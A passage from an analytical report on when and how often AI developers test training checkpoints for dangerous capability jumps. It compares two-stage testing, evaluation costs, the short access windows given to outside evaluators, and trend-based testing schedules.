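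A two-stage test does better. The developer gives every run a short test, then gives a longer one with new questions only to the runs that score suspiciously well. The long test in the next table has four times as many questions, so it costs four times as much and has half the noise.

| Procedure for 100 runs | Cost, in short tests | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of detecting a real jump |
|---|---|---|---|
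| Short test, 5% threshold | 100 | 99% | 91% |
| Short test, strict threshold | 100 | 5% | 39% |
| Short test, then long test for about 5% of runs | 120 | 5% | 91% |
| Short test, then long test for about 20% of runs | 180 | 5% | 98% |
| Long test for every run | 400 | 5% | 99.7% |

The threshold on the short test should be fairly low, because an unnecessary long test does much less harm than a missed jump. The long test needs new questions because a run that scored well by luck on the short test would probably score well on the same questions again. If the short test does not measure the dangerous ability, adding the long test won't help. A developer can partly guard against this by also giving the long test to a few randomly chosen runs.

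OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model followed a similar sequence. On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. OpenAI had already paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run before the August announcement to strengthen safeguards, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. A developer can take temporary precautions after a first worrying result and lift them if a second test does not confirm it.

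### Costs and testing time

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. At that price, testing 100 checkpoints once would cost about $440,000, and testing each one eight times to average out noise would cost about $3.6 million. The article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so testing eight times would add only about 4% to 7% to that cost.

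Frontier developers can therefore probably afford frequent tests, at least of this kind. Frequent testing is harder to afford for outside evaluators and developers of small models. For small models with many checkpoints, such as the Pythia models, testing every checkpoint can cost more than training.

Short tests are also easier to make for some abilities than for others. For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, which work through long tasks, the best comparable reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Many of the most worrying abilities, such as hacking, involve agent tasks, so a good first-stage test for them may still require a lot of computation.

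AISI's software saves money by stopping a test once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it ran 57% to 97% fewer attempts than planned without affecting the scores. It needs more data when the estimate is below 1%, so the savings would probably be smaller for abilities that a model rarely shows.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. According to miclchen, AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. miclchen compiled these figures with the help of an AI model, and they cover only models whose testing times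 are public, so they do not establish a trend. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks.

If a full assessment takes 20 business days and a developer saves an important checkpoint every week, four assessments will be in progress at any time. Outsiders can't keep up that pace if they get access only shortly before a release. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment by independent evaluators with access similar to employees', and detailed public reports at least quarterly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

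### If drift matters more than luck

One could object that most progress comes from drift, so a testing calendar based on the trend is enough. The numbers partly support this. Anthropic's earlier trend line rises by 6.8 points in six months. If runs had a standard deviation of one point on that index and their number doubled in the same period, the allowance for chance would be 2.3 points. The trend would then account for three-quarters of the total margin of 9.1 points, and testing on a calendar with that margin would also cover ordinary luck.

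But the trend itself can change. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold in six months, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.2-fold, so a schedule based on the older rate would leave too little margin. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend line. A model like it, arriving six months after the last test, would be 12.6 points above the old level, beyond the 9.1-point margin. Testing each new run would catch such a jump whatever its cause.

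A broad index can also hide a large gain in one dangerous ability, and the trend in average scores is a poor guide to when such a gain will come. The trend can still help set the longest acceptable gap between thorough tests. A developer probably does few enough full-scale runs within that gap to test each one.
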